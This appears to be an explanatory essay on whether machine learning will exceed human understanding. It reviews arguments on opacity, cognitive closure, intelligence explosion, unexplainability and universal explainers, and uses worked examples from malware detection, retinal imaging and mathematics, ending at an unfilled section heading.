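# Will machine learning exceed human understanding, and will people still be needed to train and control it?

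## What it means for a machine to exceed human understanding

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of from rules a programmer writes. People now use it to filter email, read medical scans, catch malicious software and prove theorems. Two claims about its future often appear together. The first is that learning systems will arrive at results and methods that people cannot comprehend. The second is that people will still be needed to teach the systems, choose their data and approve what they do. Computer security companies often make the second claim. Palo Alto Networks writes that human analysts still have to teach the algorithms to recognise new malware, and Kaspersky's *The Human AI Partnership in Cyber Defense* argues that keeping people in control makes breaches of policy and law less likely.

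Whether machines will exceed human understanding is a question about knowledge, while whether people must train and supervise them is about who does which job and who has the authority to say no. Answering one question does not settle the other. A system could find things that nobody understands and still depend on data that people collected. People fully understand how a thermostat works, yet it runs without supervision.

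### Four things the phrase can mean

Sometimes "exceeding human understanding" means only that a machine performs better than people. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone alive, but anyone who learned long multiplication knows how multiplication works. Another example is the proof of the four colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that ran for more than a month and checked 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points and lines) faster than any person could. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, so they could say at any moment which graph it had reached and what it was doing there.

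The phrase can also mean that people cannot follow how a machine reaches its answer. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists looking at a photograph of the back of the eye cannot tell a man's from a woman's better than chance. Neural networks can tell them apart. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that one network achieved an area under the curve of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph of each sex, it would rank the pair correctly about 97 times in 100. They add that the features responsible remain elusive, even to researchers who map which parts of the image the network weights most heavily.

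In other cases people can check a result without understanding why it holds. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, implied that a map built from polynomials must be reversible as a whole if it is reversible close to every point. In July 2026 an AI model, Fable, helped to find a counterexample in three variables, which a short calculation confirms. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, which makes the map reversible close to every point, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible as a whole. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), wrote that the example looked at first like a "massive miracle" because about 1,300 coefficients had to vanish together, while a polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust. *Counterexamples to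 the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the counterexample to 19 July and a geometric explanation, in terms of the lines that touch a curve in the plane, to 23 July, four days later.

In the strongest sense, a machine exceeds human understanding when no person could ever understand its result, however long they worked at it. Nobody has a confirmed example. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a machine-assembled proof of 166 pages that, as far as anyone knows, no one has read in full. Someone might still be able to read and understand it, but the paper also describes hypothetical later proofs too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a different obstacle, that a language model might sort the world by distinctions for which people have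 no adequate concept. They separate this from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but grasp once they hear them, and they treat whether this happens in real models as an open empirical question. The next section covers arguments that such a barrier must exist.

These meanings are easy to confuse. When a network beats doctors at some task, doctors may still be able to learn what it picks up, and a proof that puzzles everyone at first may be a lecture topic a week later.

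### How people make a learning system

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual recipe for supervised learning. Researchers start with many instances, each labelled with the right answer. They choose a family of mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the label. An algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss on the training data. Finally, the researchers test the result on instances not used in training.

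A small malware detector illustrates all of this with sums a person can do by hand. Suppose it checks five yes-or-no facts about a file, adds the weights of those that are true, adds a fixed amount, and flags the file if the total is above zero. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Unsigned file | Signed game launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is packed (compressed or disguised) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
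| Starts itself when the computer boots | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Carries a known publisher's signature | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Writes into other programs' memory | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Shows the user a window | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed amount | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The detector flags both files, and anyone who reads the table can explain why. Writing into other programs' memory contributes most to the unsigned file's score. Without that and the packing, the file would total −0.1 and pass. The reader can also predict the verdict on a file that hasn't been written yet. This is understanding in the full sense, which means grasping why something is true well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases.

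Now suppose that the game launcher is harmless, so the verdict on it is wrong. Let the label be +1 for malicious and −1 for clean, and let the loss be the squared difference between total and label. For the launcher that is (0.2 − (−1))² = 1.44. The standard correction, known as gradient descent, is:

new weight = old weight − 2 × rate × (total − label) × feature

where the feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the rate is a small number that the developer picks. With a rate of 0.05, the correction is 2 × 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.12. The four weights that apply to the launcher each fall by 0.12, and so does the fixed amount. Its total drops by 0.6 to −0.4, which is now a correct verdict, and the loss shrinks to 0.36. The unsigned file, which shares three of those features, slips from 1.4 to 0.92 and stays flagged. Training is this kind of step over and over, across a great many files.

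The final test matters because weights that suit the training data may fail on other data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians trained on 84,743 retinal photographs. The model predicted sex correctly 86.5% of the time when tested on photographs from the same collection, but only 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from another eye centre.

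Somebody also had to decide that those five facts about a file were worth recording. In the World Economic Forum's *Machine learning* (2016), a Kaspersky Lab author stressed that choosing what to measure was still a human task, and that how well it was done depended on the researchers' expertise.

A deep neural network follows the same recipe with a different family of functions. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a function whose graph is not a straight line, and sends the result to the next layer. Anyone with access to the file can print out all the weights, possibly billions of them, but Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls the logic they encode "largely semantically unintelligible". The weight 0.9 in the little detector multiplies something with a name, whereas a weight in the middle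 of a deep network multiplies the output of other units, which is already a blend of blends. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that networks often learn abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to individual weights, so a complete list of weights may be the wrong thing to ask for. A later section covers the results of interpretability research, which looks for more useful descriptions inside trained networks.

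Yamashita's group also predicts sex from retinal photographs with a regression, a model similar to the malware detector but with terms that people can read. It uses 42 measurements of each photograph and is right 80.4% of the time in people over 40. In women, the optic disc tends to be more oval, the blood vessels run closer to the centre of vision, and the area around the disc is greener. Yamashita and colleagues compare the 80.4% with an accuracy of 97% for deep learning, but that figure was an area under the curve of 0.97, which is not a percentage of correct answers. The clinicians' network, whose area under the curve was 0.93, was right 86.5% and 78.6% of the time in two tests. The readable model's loss of accuracy is probably smaller than 17 points, though the studies used different eyes, so these figures can't give the exact difference.

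### Opaque to whom, and for what

Most philosophical writing on this subject starts from two definitions in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything in it that matters to its result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which have too many steps, and run too fast, for anyone to follow.

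Taken strictly, the stronger definition is easy to satisfy. No one could work through every step of Appel and Haken's month-long computation, but it isn't baffling, because they knew the rule it followed and the code that carried out the rule. Whether a process meets the definition therefore depends heavily on which of its elements matter, and Humphreys leaves that open. One mathematician may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

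"Impossible" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Zednik takes it to reflect practical limits on time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce how much is impossible to understand. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that people may be able to replace one process with a less opaque one, although each person's capacities limit how far opacity can be reduced. Humphreys concedes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for something that computers now calculate numerically.

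Opacity in Humphreys's sense is a property of a process, not of the fact it discovers. For example, a mathematician can follow the geometry of the Jacobian counterexample without knowing what happened inside Fable. Showing that no person can trace how a machine reached a result therefore doesn't show that the result itself exceeds human understanding.

Opacity also varies from person to person. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues asked 26 ophthalmologists to identify a person's sex from the retina. They performed at chance, no better than 31 non-experts. After the researchers taught them the newly identified features, their scores rose sharply. The ophthalmologists did not learn everything that a network uses, but the task was no longer completely opaque to them.

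The purpose of an explanation matters as much. Zednik gives the example of a bank that uses a learned model to assess loan applicants. The teller needs to know what to enter in each box and which output is the risk score. The engineer who has to fix the model needs to know how it computes that score from the inputs. A regulator wants to know whether it treats applicants lawfully. An explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others. Some systems are opaque for reasons unrelated to learning. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret and, judging by its documentation, not because it is complicated.

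Duede and Davey note that the procedure for training a network is transparent. Students write it out in a first course, and the correction to the malware detector above is a one-line example. The trained network is not transparent, because nobody wrote the rule it ends up following. Stein and Raidl think that even the training is less transparent than this suggests. Its designers know each step, but they do not fully understand the course that millions of steps take, which can depend heavily on the weights' random starting values.

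### Understanding, verification and control

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that when people could confirm a mathematical proof only by reading it, understanding was a by-product of the checking. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written as code, can confirm a proof without giving anyone that understanding. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) therefore treats solving a problem, verifying the solution and getting people to understand it as separate goals. He warns that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that none of them can explain.

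Even in the automated case, people need to understand the question, though not necessarily the answer. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Outside mathematics there is seldom an exact checker. No software can certify that a file is malicious the way a proof assistant certifies a theorem, so people rely on a system's track record, and philosophers disagree about how much a track record is worth. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a graph can be coloured with four colours, and deny that its output gives anyone mathematical knowledge. Doboszewski and Elder, writing about astronomy, argue that scientists can establish a method's reliability without knowing how it works, as they do with instruments, if other methods provide independent checks. Both may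 be right about their own fields. A security team can accept a known error rate where mathematicians would want proof.

Control is the power to approve, refuse, stop or change what a system does, and it does not depend on understanding the system. An analyst who must approve an action before the software cuts a computer off from the network has control even without being able to follow the verdict behind it. An outside researcher may understand the same detector thoroughly and have no say in what it does. When security firms ask for human control, they mainly have in mind the analyst's knowledge of the business rather than of the machine. Kaspersky, for example, cites the analyst's grasp of an organisation's norms, legal duties and exceptions. A firm can therefore say, without contradicting itself, that nobody can explain its detector and that its analysts are indispensable.

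## The argument that learning systems will pass what people can comprehend

Several separate arguments support the view that learning systems will pass what people can comprehend. They concern the number of steps a machine takes, the limits of human minds, what an explanation is, which concepts a trained model uses, and what its developers reward. A good objection to one may not affect the others.

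### More steps than anyone can read

The simplest argument is about size. Humphreys holds that a computer simulation has too many steps for any person, or any team sharing the work, to follow. Scientists rely on the results anyway, so they face what he calls the "anthropocentric predicament" of having to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

A person reading one parameter per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion-parameter model. A million people could divide the work and finish in about twelve days, but each would have read only a millionth of the model, and none would know how the parts work together. Following what the model does would take even longer, because it reuses many of its parameters for every word it produces.

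This arithmetic doesn't show that a person would need to read all those numbers to understand the model. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it. Humphreys takes the remark to show that some simulations call for new descriptions at a larger scale. It also shows that people understand water without following its molecules.

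*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) raises a dilemma about whether scientists can know every step that matters in a climate simulation. If they divide it into large steps, such as solving its equations for one moment, there are few enough to know. If they divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart considers a fix by Durán and Formanek, who define a process as opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Most simulations are opaque by that definition, however scientists divide them. But people can understand a computation that they could never check by hand, as Appel and Haken did with their computer proof of the four-color theorem.

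The dilemma has less force against deep networks, because nobody knows in advance what the larger units are. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) reviews later work in which Humphreys extends his argument to these networks. A network's representations are typically *distributed*, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many. There may be no part of the network that matches a scientist's term, and Humphreys suspects that some representations pick out aspects of the world that people cannot interpret at all.

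Ratti replies that a model's opacity matters for some scientific goals and not for others. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer have to match parts of the model to genes, molecules and processes, which Ratti thinks is impossible for the best-performing models. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular classes, they can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. This shows that scientists can use an opaque model responsibly, though Ratti concedes that they don't learn from it how the cancer works.

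Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity of training may be irreducible, because removing its causes would change how networks learn. Those causes are the influence of the starting weights, the effect of each correction on the next, and the dependence of the whole process on the training data. If so, people might never be able to retrace how a network got its weights, though they could still study the final weights.

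This kind of opacity is also ordinary. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, observes that human minds are often opaque to each other in exactly Humphreys's sense, and that people have no access to many of their own brain processes even when they can track the inputs and outputs. If too many hidden steps were enough to put something beyond human understanding, other people's minds would be beyond it too.

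### Minds with limits

A different argument starts from the limits of the human mind and doesn't depend on the size of the machine. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as the electron. Electrons are still real even though monkeys can't think about them. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He is sure that this property exists and is perfectly natural, but he argues that neither introspection nor the study of the brain will ever reveal it.

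McGinn took the general idea partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes *problems*, which fall within human cognitive capacities, from *mysteries*, which don't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) regards the existence of mysteries as a truism of biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit mental capacities in the same way. No amount of training will get a rat through a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because the rat lacks the concept of a prime number. Whether something is a mystery therefore depends on the kind of creature trying to understand it. Chomsky imagines a "differently structured intelligence" that finds human mysteries simple and wonders why people can't solve them.

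Neither of them is writing about machine learning in these works. Their claims support a conclusion about machines only if some important truth is beyond human understanding, a learning system does not share that limit, and the system will find the truth in question. It is hard to deny that people have limits of some kind, but nobody knows where those limits are. McGinn concedes that long failure to solve a problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also discusses John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that people would never reach the true science of matter, and says it now looks as if Locke was wrong.

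Chomsky interprets the same history in the opposite way, which would mean that Locke was right about matter. Isaac Newton showed that bodies attract each other across empty space, though he thought the idea absurd. According to Chomsky, physicists never made it conceivable. Instead, they stopped seeking a world they could conceive and settled for theories of the world that they could understand, and later generations forgot that the aim had changed.

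That should make the argument less alarming. If physicists can state, teach and apply a theory of something they find inconceivable, people might do the same with a machine's discovery. They would then understand it in the sense used so far, which requires only that they can explain it and use it in new cases. A discovery would be closed to people in McGinn's sense only if they could not grasp even the theory of it.

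The supposition about machines is no more certain. A model that learned from human writing may have picked up human limits along with human knowledge, or it may have different blind spots from ours. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human progress in explanation is unbounded, which would support the case that people can understand whatever machines find. Chomsky replies that something unbounded can still be limited, since there are infinitely many English sentences but none of them are Greek.

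### A machine that designs better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that machines would not stay near the human level. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

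In the passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. He also expected that its builders would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Gradient descent doesn't require this understanding, which is one reason people can now build systems whose workings they can't explain.

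Good's reasoning shows that better machines would follow, but not how much better. Suppose each improvement is half as large as the one before. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never passes 2, so the explosion slows toward a halt. If each improvement is at least as large as the one before, the total grows without limit. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly design gets harder, and we can't determine that from Good's definition.

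People routinely understand designs they could never have invented, as most students of calculus do. Good's argument therefore applies to comprehension only if a sufficiently clever designer's work is too hard for people even to follow.

### Explanations that are too large or too hard

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to supply that step in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of giving an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible for certain decisions made by an intelligent system. He defines *incomprehensibility* as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

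His example is a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation of a decision would include all hundred facts and all the network's weights, but that would be a copy of the network, which helps nobody. Giving only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed.

Yampolskiy supports the general claim with a counting argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision, so it is a kind of lossless compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no method can shorten them all without giving two of them the same code. Any method can shorten fewer than one in 512 long strings by ten digits or more.

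The counting argument proves that most strings cannot be compressed much, but a trained network is not a random string. A million alternating zeros and ones can be described in a few words because they follow a pattern, and people train networks on data they expect to have patterns. An accurate explanation of a decision also does not need to reproduce the whole calculation. If an applicant's debts were so large that the application would have failed whatever the other facts were, then "the debts were too large" is a short, comprehensible and true explanation. Many decisions will be less clear-cut, and for those Yampolskiy's trade-off between accuracy and simplicity may well be real. He accepts that simple systems such as noughts and crosses are fully explainable. The counting argument does not establish his conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

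In his argument for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long, and people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine can hold billions. Programmers could rewrite any network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but Yampolskiy notes that people could read it without understanding it. I think this is his best point because it doesn't assume superhuman cleverness.

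His other arguments are weaker. He expects people to be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high, but an IQ score ranks people against each other and does not measure how hard an idea is. He also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved within a given formal system. He reasons that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But the finite record of a program's run always proves that the program gave the output it did. Gödel's theorem could at most rule out a proof that the output was correct, and a machine reasoning within the same formal system would lack that proof too.

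The argument depends heavily on the standard set by the words "100%" and "completely". Yampolskiy points out that people can't explain how they recognise faces and often make up reasons for their choices afterwards. He takes this as evidence that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. The same facts are equally a reason to think the standard is too strict, since people understand one another well enough for most purposes without meeting it.

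Philosophers have traditionally held that to know something, a person needs a justification for believing it. In *Our machines now have knowledge we'll never understand*, a 2017 Wired article that Yampolskiy quotes at length, David Weinberger argues that the justification for many beliefs will soon consist of machine models that no human mind can comprehend. He concludes that knowledge can no longer exist only in people's heads. He thinks people will accept this because these models will often predict better than the ones people can follow.

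A doctor who trusts such a model can justify that trust by pointing to its record on past patients, which the doctor understands. But this doesn't explain why the record is so good. Weinberger's possible answer, which is the more troubling part of his case, is that so many things in the world may affect one another that no short general principle exists. If so, a more intelligent species would be no better off, because the obstacle would be the world's complexity rather than the limits of human minds.

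### Concepts that people do not have

Pierucci and colleagues use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a language model uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They begin with a counting argument. At any moment, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, the outputs of its units. A property is any set of such states. The states in which the model represents Paris form one property, and an arbitrary set of states with nothing in common forms another.

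Descriptions, by contrast, are finite strings of symbols. Someone could list them all, shortest first, so there are no more of them than whole numbers. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and by a theorem of Georg Cantor there are more sets of states than whole numbers. Some properties must therefore have no finite description.

Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. With *N* states there are 2^*N* properties, and a long enough list can describe any of them, but the lists quickly become unmanageable. Forty on-off units have about 1.1 trillion states, and most of their properties take roughly 1.1 trillion binary digits, or 137 gigabytes, to describe.

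The counting argument doesn't show that any trained model uses a property that nobody can name. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that most of these sets are arbitrary, and they count something as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. A network is also a finite program, so its weights, together with a note of which outputs to look at, give a finite description of any property it computes. That description might be as long as the model, and the worry is that it would mean nothing to a reader. The counting argument doesn't address that worry, because it is only about whether a description exists.

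Their better argument is that many methods for finding concepts inside a model start from a concept people already have, such as refusal or truthfulness. These methods need examples that people have labelled with the concept, so they can be expected to find familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues still expect a large overlap between a model's concepts and human ideas, because language models learn mostly from human writing. They give an imaginary example of a concept that might fall outside this overlap: a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that alters a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact.

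To find real examples, they propose looking for an internal structure that meets three conditions:

- Researchers can locate it repeatedly across many contexts.
- Changing it changes what the model does.
- Attempts to say what it means stay weak or unstable, even though the structure itself is stable.

The second condition calls for an experiment. Researchers strengthen the structure, or replace it with a justified reference value, and compare the model's behaviour with what happens after a random change of matching size. The effect need not make sense to anyone. It might be a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. Because a search through many structures and many effects will turn up coincidences, they want researchers to fix the procedure and repeat the test on fresh data. A Bayes factor then weighs the evidence:

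Bayes factor = probability of the data if the structure has its own effect ÷ probability of the data if any similar disturbance would do the same

A value well above one is evidence for a specific effect. Researchers can also map the structure's geometry, for instance by recording which other representations are near it.

These tests could show that a structure is real and matters to the model, but not that it is beyond human concepts, because the third condition establishes only that people have so far failed to explain it in those terms. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. They propose a programme for finding xeno-representations but report no confirmed case.

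### Training that never rewards clarity

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd gives a reason to expect incomprehensible results even if people could, in principle, understand everything. His essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, prompted by a 166-page machine proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, discusses systems that learn to prove theorems by having a proof assistant check their attempts. Readers' opinions don't affect the reward, so a lucid ten-page proof and a tangled one of ten thousand pages earn the same reward if both are valid. Because nothing in the training favours the lucid proof, Gamburd expects unreadable proofs before long.

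The point applies beyond mathematics. The malware detector's loss function had no term for how easily a person could follow the weights. The detector was readable because it had only five features, each named by a person. Ratti describes a similar pressure on scientists. Cancer researchers who adopt machine learning tend to move from explaining mechanisms towards prediction and classification, because the models do these well and explain mechanisms badly.

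A machine indifferent to clarity may still produce clear proofs, however, because they may be easier to find. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test, which Gamburd describes, in which a machine with no access to existing theory has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement in number theory that Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s with a large body of abstract theory. Sarnak predicts that the machine would fail, because he thinks most theorems of this kind depend on the theories that mathematicians also use to understand and communicate their ideas. If so, a machine built only to find correct proofs would still have to develop theories that people could learn. Sarnak says that if he is wrong, mathematicians will know that statements of great interest are true without knowing why.

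Developers could also change the reward to favor shorter proofs, or train a second system to rewrite proofs until human readers can follow them. Gamburd's argument is therefore about what will happen by default, and its strength depends on how much extra work it takes to make proofs clear and whether anyone is willing to do it.

### How far each argument reaches

The arguments support different senses of "exceeding human understanding", from better performance to results that no person could ever understand.

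| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | People cannot follow every step of how a machine works |
| Limited minds | Some truths may be permanently beyond people, whether or not a machine finds them |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Machines will outperform people |
| Unexplainability | People cannot follow some decisions in full detail |
| Incomprehensibility | No person could ever understand some explanations, if understanding has to be complete |
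| Knowledge resting on machine models | People will rely on results without understanding them |
| Alien concepts | People may be permanently unable to say what parts of a model represent |
| Rewards for correctness alone | People will be able to check results that they do not understand |

Anyone who wants to show that machines will find things no person could ever understand has to establish three claims: that there are truths human minds cannot grasp, that a machine with different limits will become capable enough to reach them, and that no person or machine could put them into terms people can learn. Nothing rules this out, but the argument is only as strong as the claim that such truths exist within a machine's reach, and so far nobody has identified one.

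## The argument that people can come to understand whatever machines find

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch describes people as *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. A machine might find an explanation first, and people might need years to learn it, but on his view they could always learn it in principle.

### Universal explainers

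Deutsch's argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions, so two minds can differ in speed and memory without differing in which programs they could run. Deutsch thinks tools can make up for a lack of either. People already write down what they would otherwise forget, and use computers to do sums that would take them centuries.

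Running a program isn't the same as understanding it, though. Someone could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch therefore needs a second claim, that the ability to create explanations is universal too. He thinks human thought became universal in a jump similar to the one between systems of numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number.

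The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack, and he thinks that proposing any other limit amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and isn't supernatural. Deutsch can fairly say that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so they are poor evidence about creatures that do. That weakens Rees's analogy, but nobody has proved that human explanations can cover everything, in the way that anyone can prove ten digits are enough to write every whole number.

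Even if Deutsch is right, a human lifespan limits how much anyone can read. Someone who reads one line of an argument every ten seconds, eight hours a day for sixty years, gets through about 63 million lines. If an explanation took a billion lines and nobody could shorten it, no one would ever finish it, even if time were the only obstacle.

Deutsch could reply that no law of nature fixes the length of a life or the size of a memory, so people may one day extend both. That doesn't help anyone who has to supervise a machine now. He could also reply that computers can handle the routine lines while people work on the ideas, as physicists already leave arithmetic to software. This reply is more useful, but it assumes that the billion lines consist of a few ideas and many routine steps. Some long explanations may not divide up that way, and universality doesn't help us tell which ones do.

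### Stating a theory and finding it intuitive

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply to McGinn's claim that human minds are closed to some truths. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), they argue that McGinn uses "understanding" for two abilities. People can *represent* a theory if they can state it accurately, and they grasp it *psychologically* if it also makes intuitive sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments show at most that some true theories would never feel intuitive, not that people could never state them.

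Relativity shows the same gap as Newton's gravity. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but engineers use the theory to correct the clocks on navigation satellites, which would otherwise run ahead of clocks on the ground by about 38 millionths of a second a day.

A defender of McGinn could say that he meant the stronger kind of failure, since he defines closure by which concepts a mind can form. Chomsky's rat fails in the prime-number maze because it can't represent primes at all, and Vlerick and Boudry's argument doesn't rule out a similar gap in people. *The end of science?* (2020), which they wrote with Taner Edis, puts the burden of proof on anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious. People extend their minds with notation, instruments and each other's help, and can combine these aids in endless ways, so the person making the claim should show that no combination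 would help. Probably nobody can show that, but the lack of proof isn't evidence that there is no limit.

### Understanding as compression

The usual answer to the argument from scale is the one that Weinberg's glass of water suggests, that understanding rarely involves following every step. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, but physicists can describe it with a short law:

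pressure × volume = number of molecules × constant × temperature

The gas law predicts, for example, that heating a sealed litre of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by a tenth. The law works because pressure averages over an enormous number of collisions, so the positions of individual molecules make no measurable difference. It cannot predict where any particular molecule will go next.

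Some processes have no such shortcut. Engineers design the functions that protect stored passwords so that changing one letter of the password changes about half the digits of the output. Each function is a short program that people understand completely, but the only way to find out what output it gives for a particular password is to run it.

A learned system can be usefully summarised if a few quantities determine the behaviour in question and changes to everything else hardly matter. There is some reason to expect this of networks that work well, because a network that succeeds on new data can't be relying only on memorised answers and must have picked up some regularity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) goes further, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.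 But a regularity may still take a long time to describe, just as a telephone directory has no short summary even though every line of it is easy to understand.

In one case from earthquake research, what a network had learned could be summarized very briefly. DeVries and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would strike. As Duede recounts, it reached an area under the curve of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in its forecasts. The network had more than 13,000 parameters. A year later Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, matched its performance with a two-parameter formula that used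 only the average slip in the main earthquake and the distance from it.

Sometimes a summary needs a concept that nobody has yet. A commenter on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines researchers studying a unit that tracks entropy, a concept they have never heard of. The unit responds more strongly when a gas gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so they conclude that the unit has several unrelated functions. A missing concept of this kind may explain the xeno-representations that Pierucci's group is looking for. The example is also a reason for optimism, since physicists eventually invented the concept of entropy and now teach it to undergraduates.

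A short rule can also fit the data by luck. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao recalls that Johann Bode found a simple pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. Astronomers later discovered Uranus, and then Ceres in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and both fitted the pattern. But Bode's rule puts Neptune about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the real figure is about 30. A summary of a network could also fit by luck, so people need to test it on cases they didn't use to make it.

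Tao also describes how mathematicians understand prime numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed in tables of primes that the number below *X* is roughly *X* divided by its natural logarithm. For a million, the formula gives 72,382, and the true count is 78,498. The formula estimates how many primes there are, but it doesn't show whether a particular number is prime. A summary of a network could similarly describe its usual behaviour well but miss the rare input that makes the network do something dangerous.

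### What researchers can read inside networks

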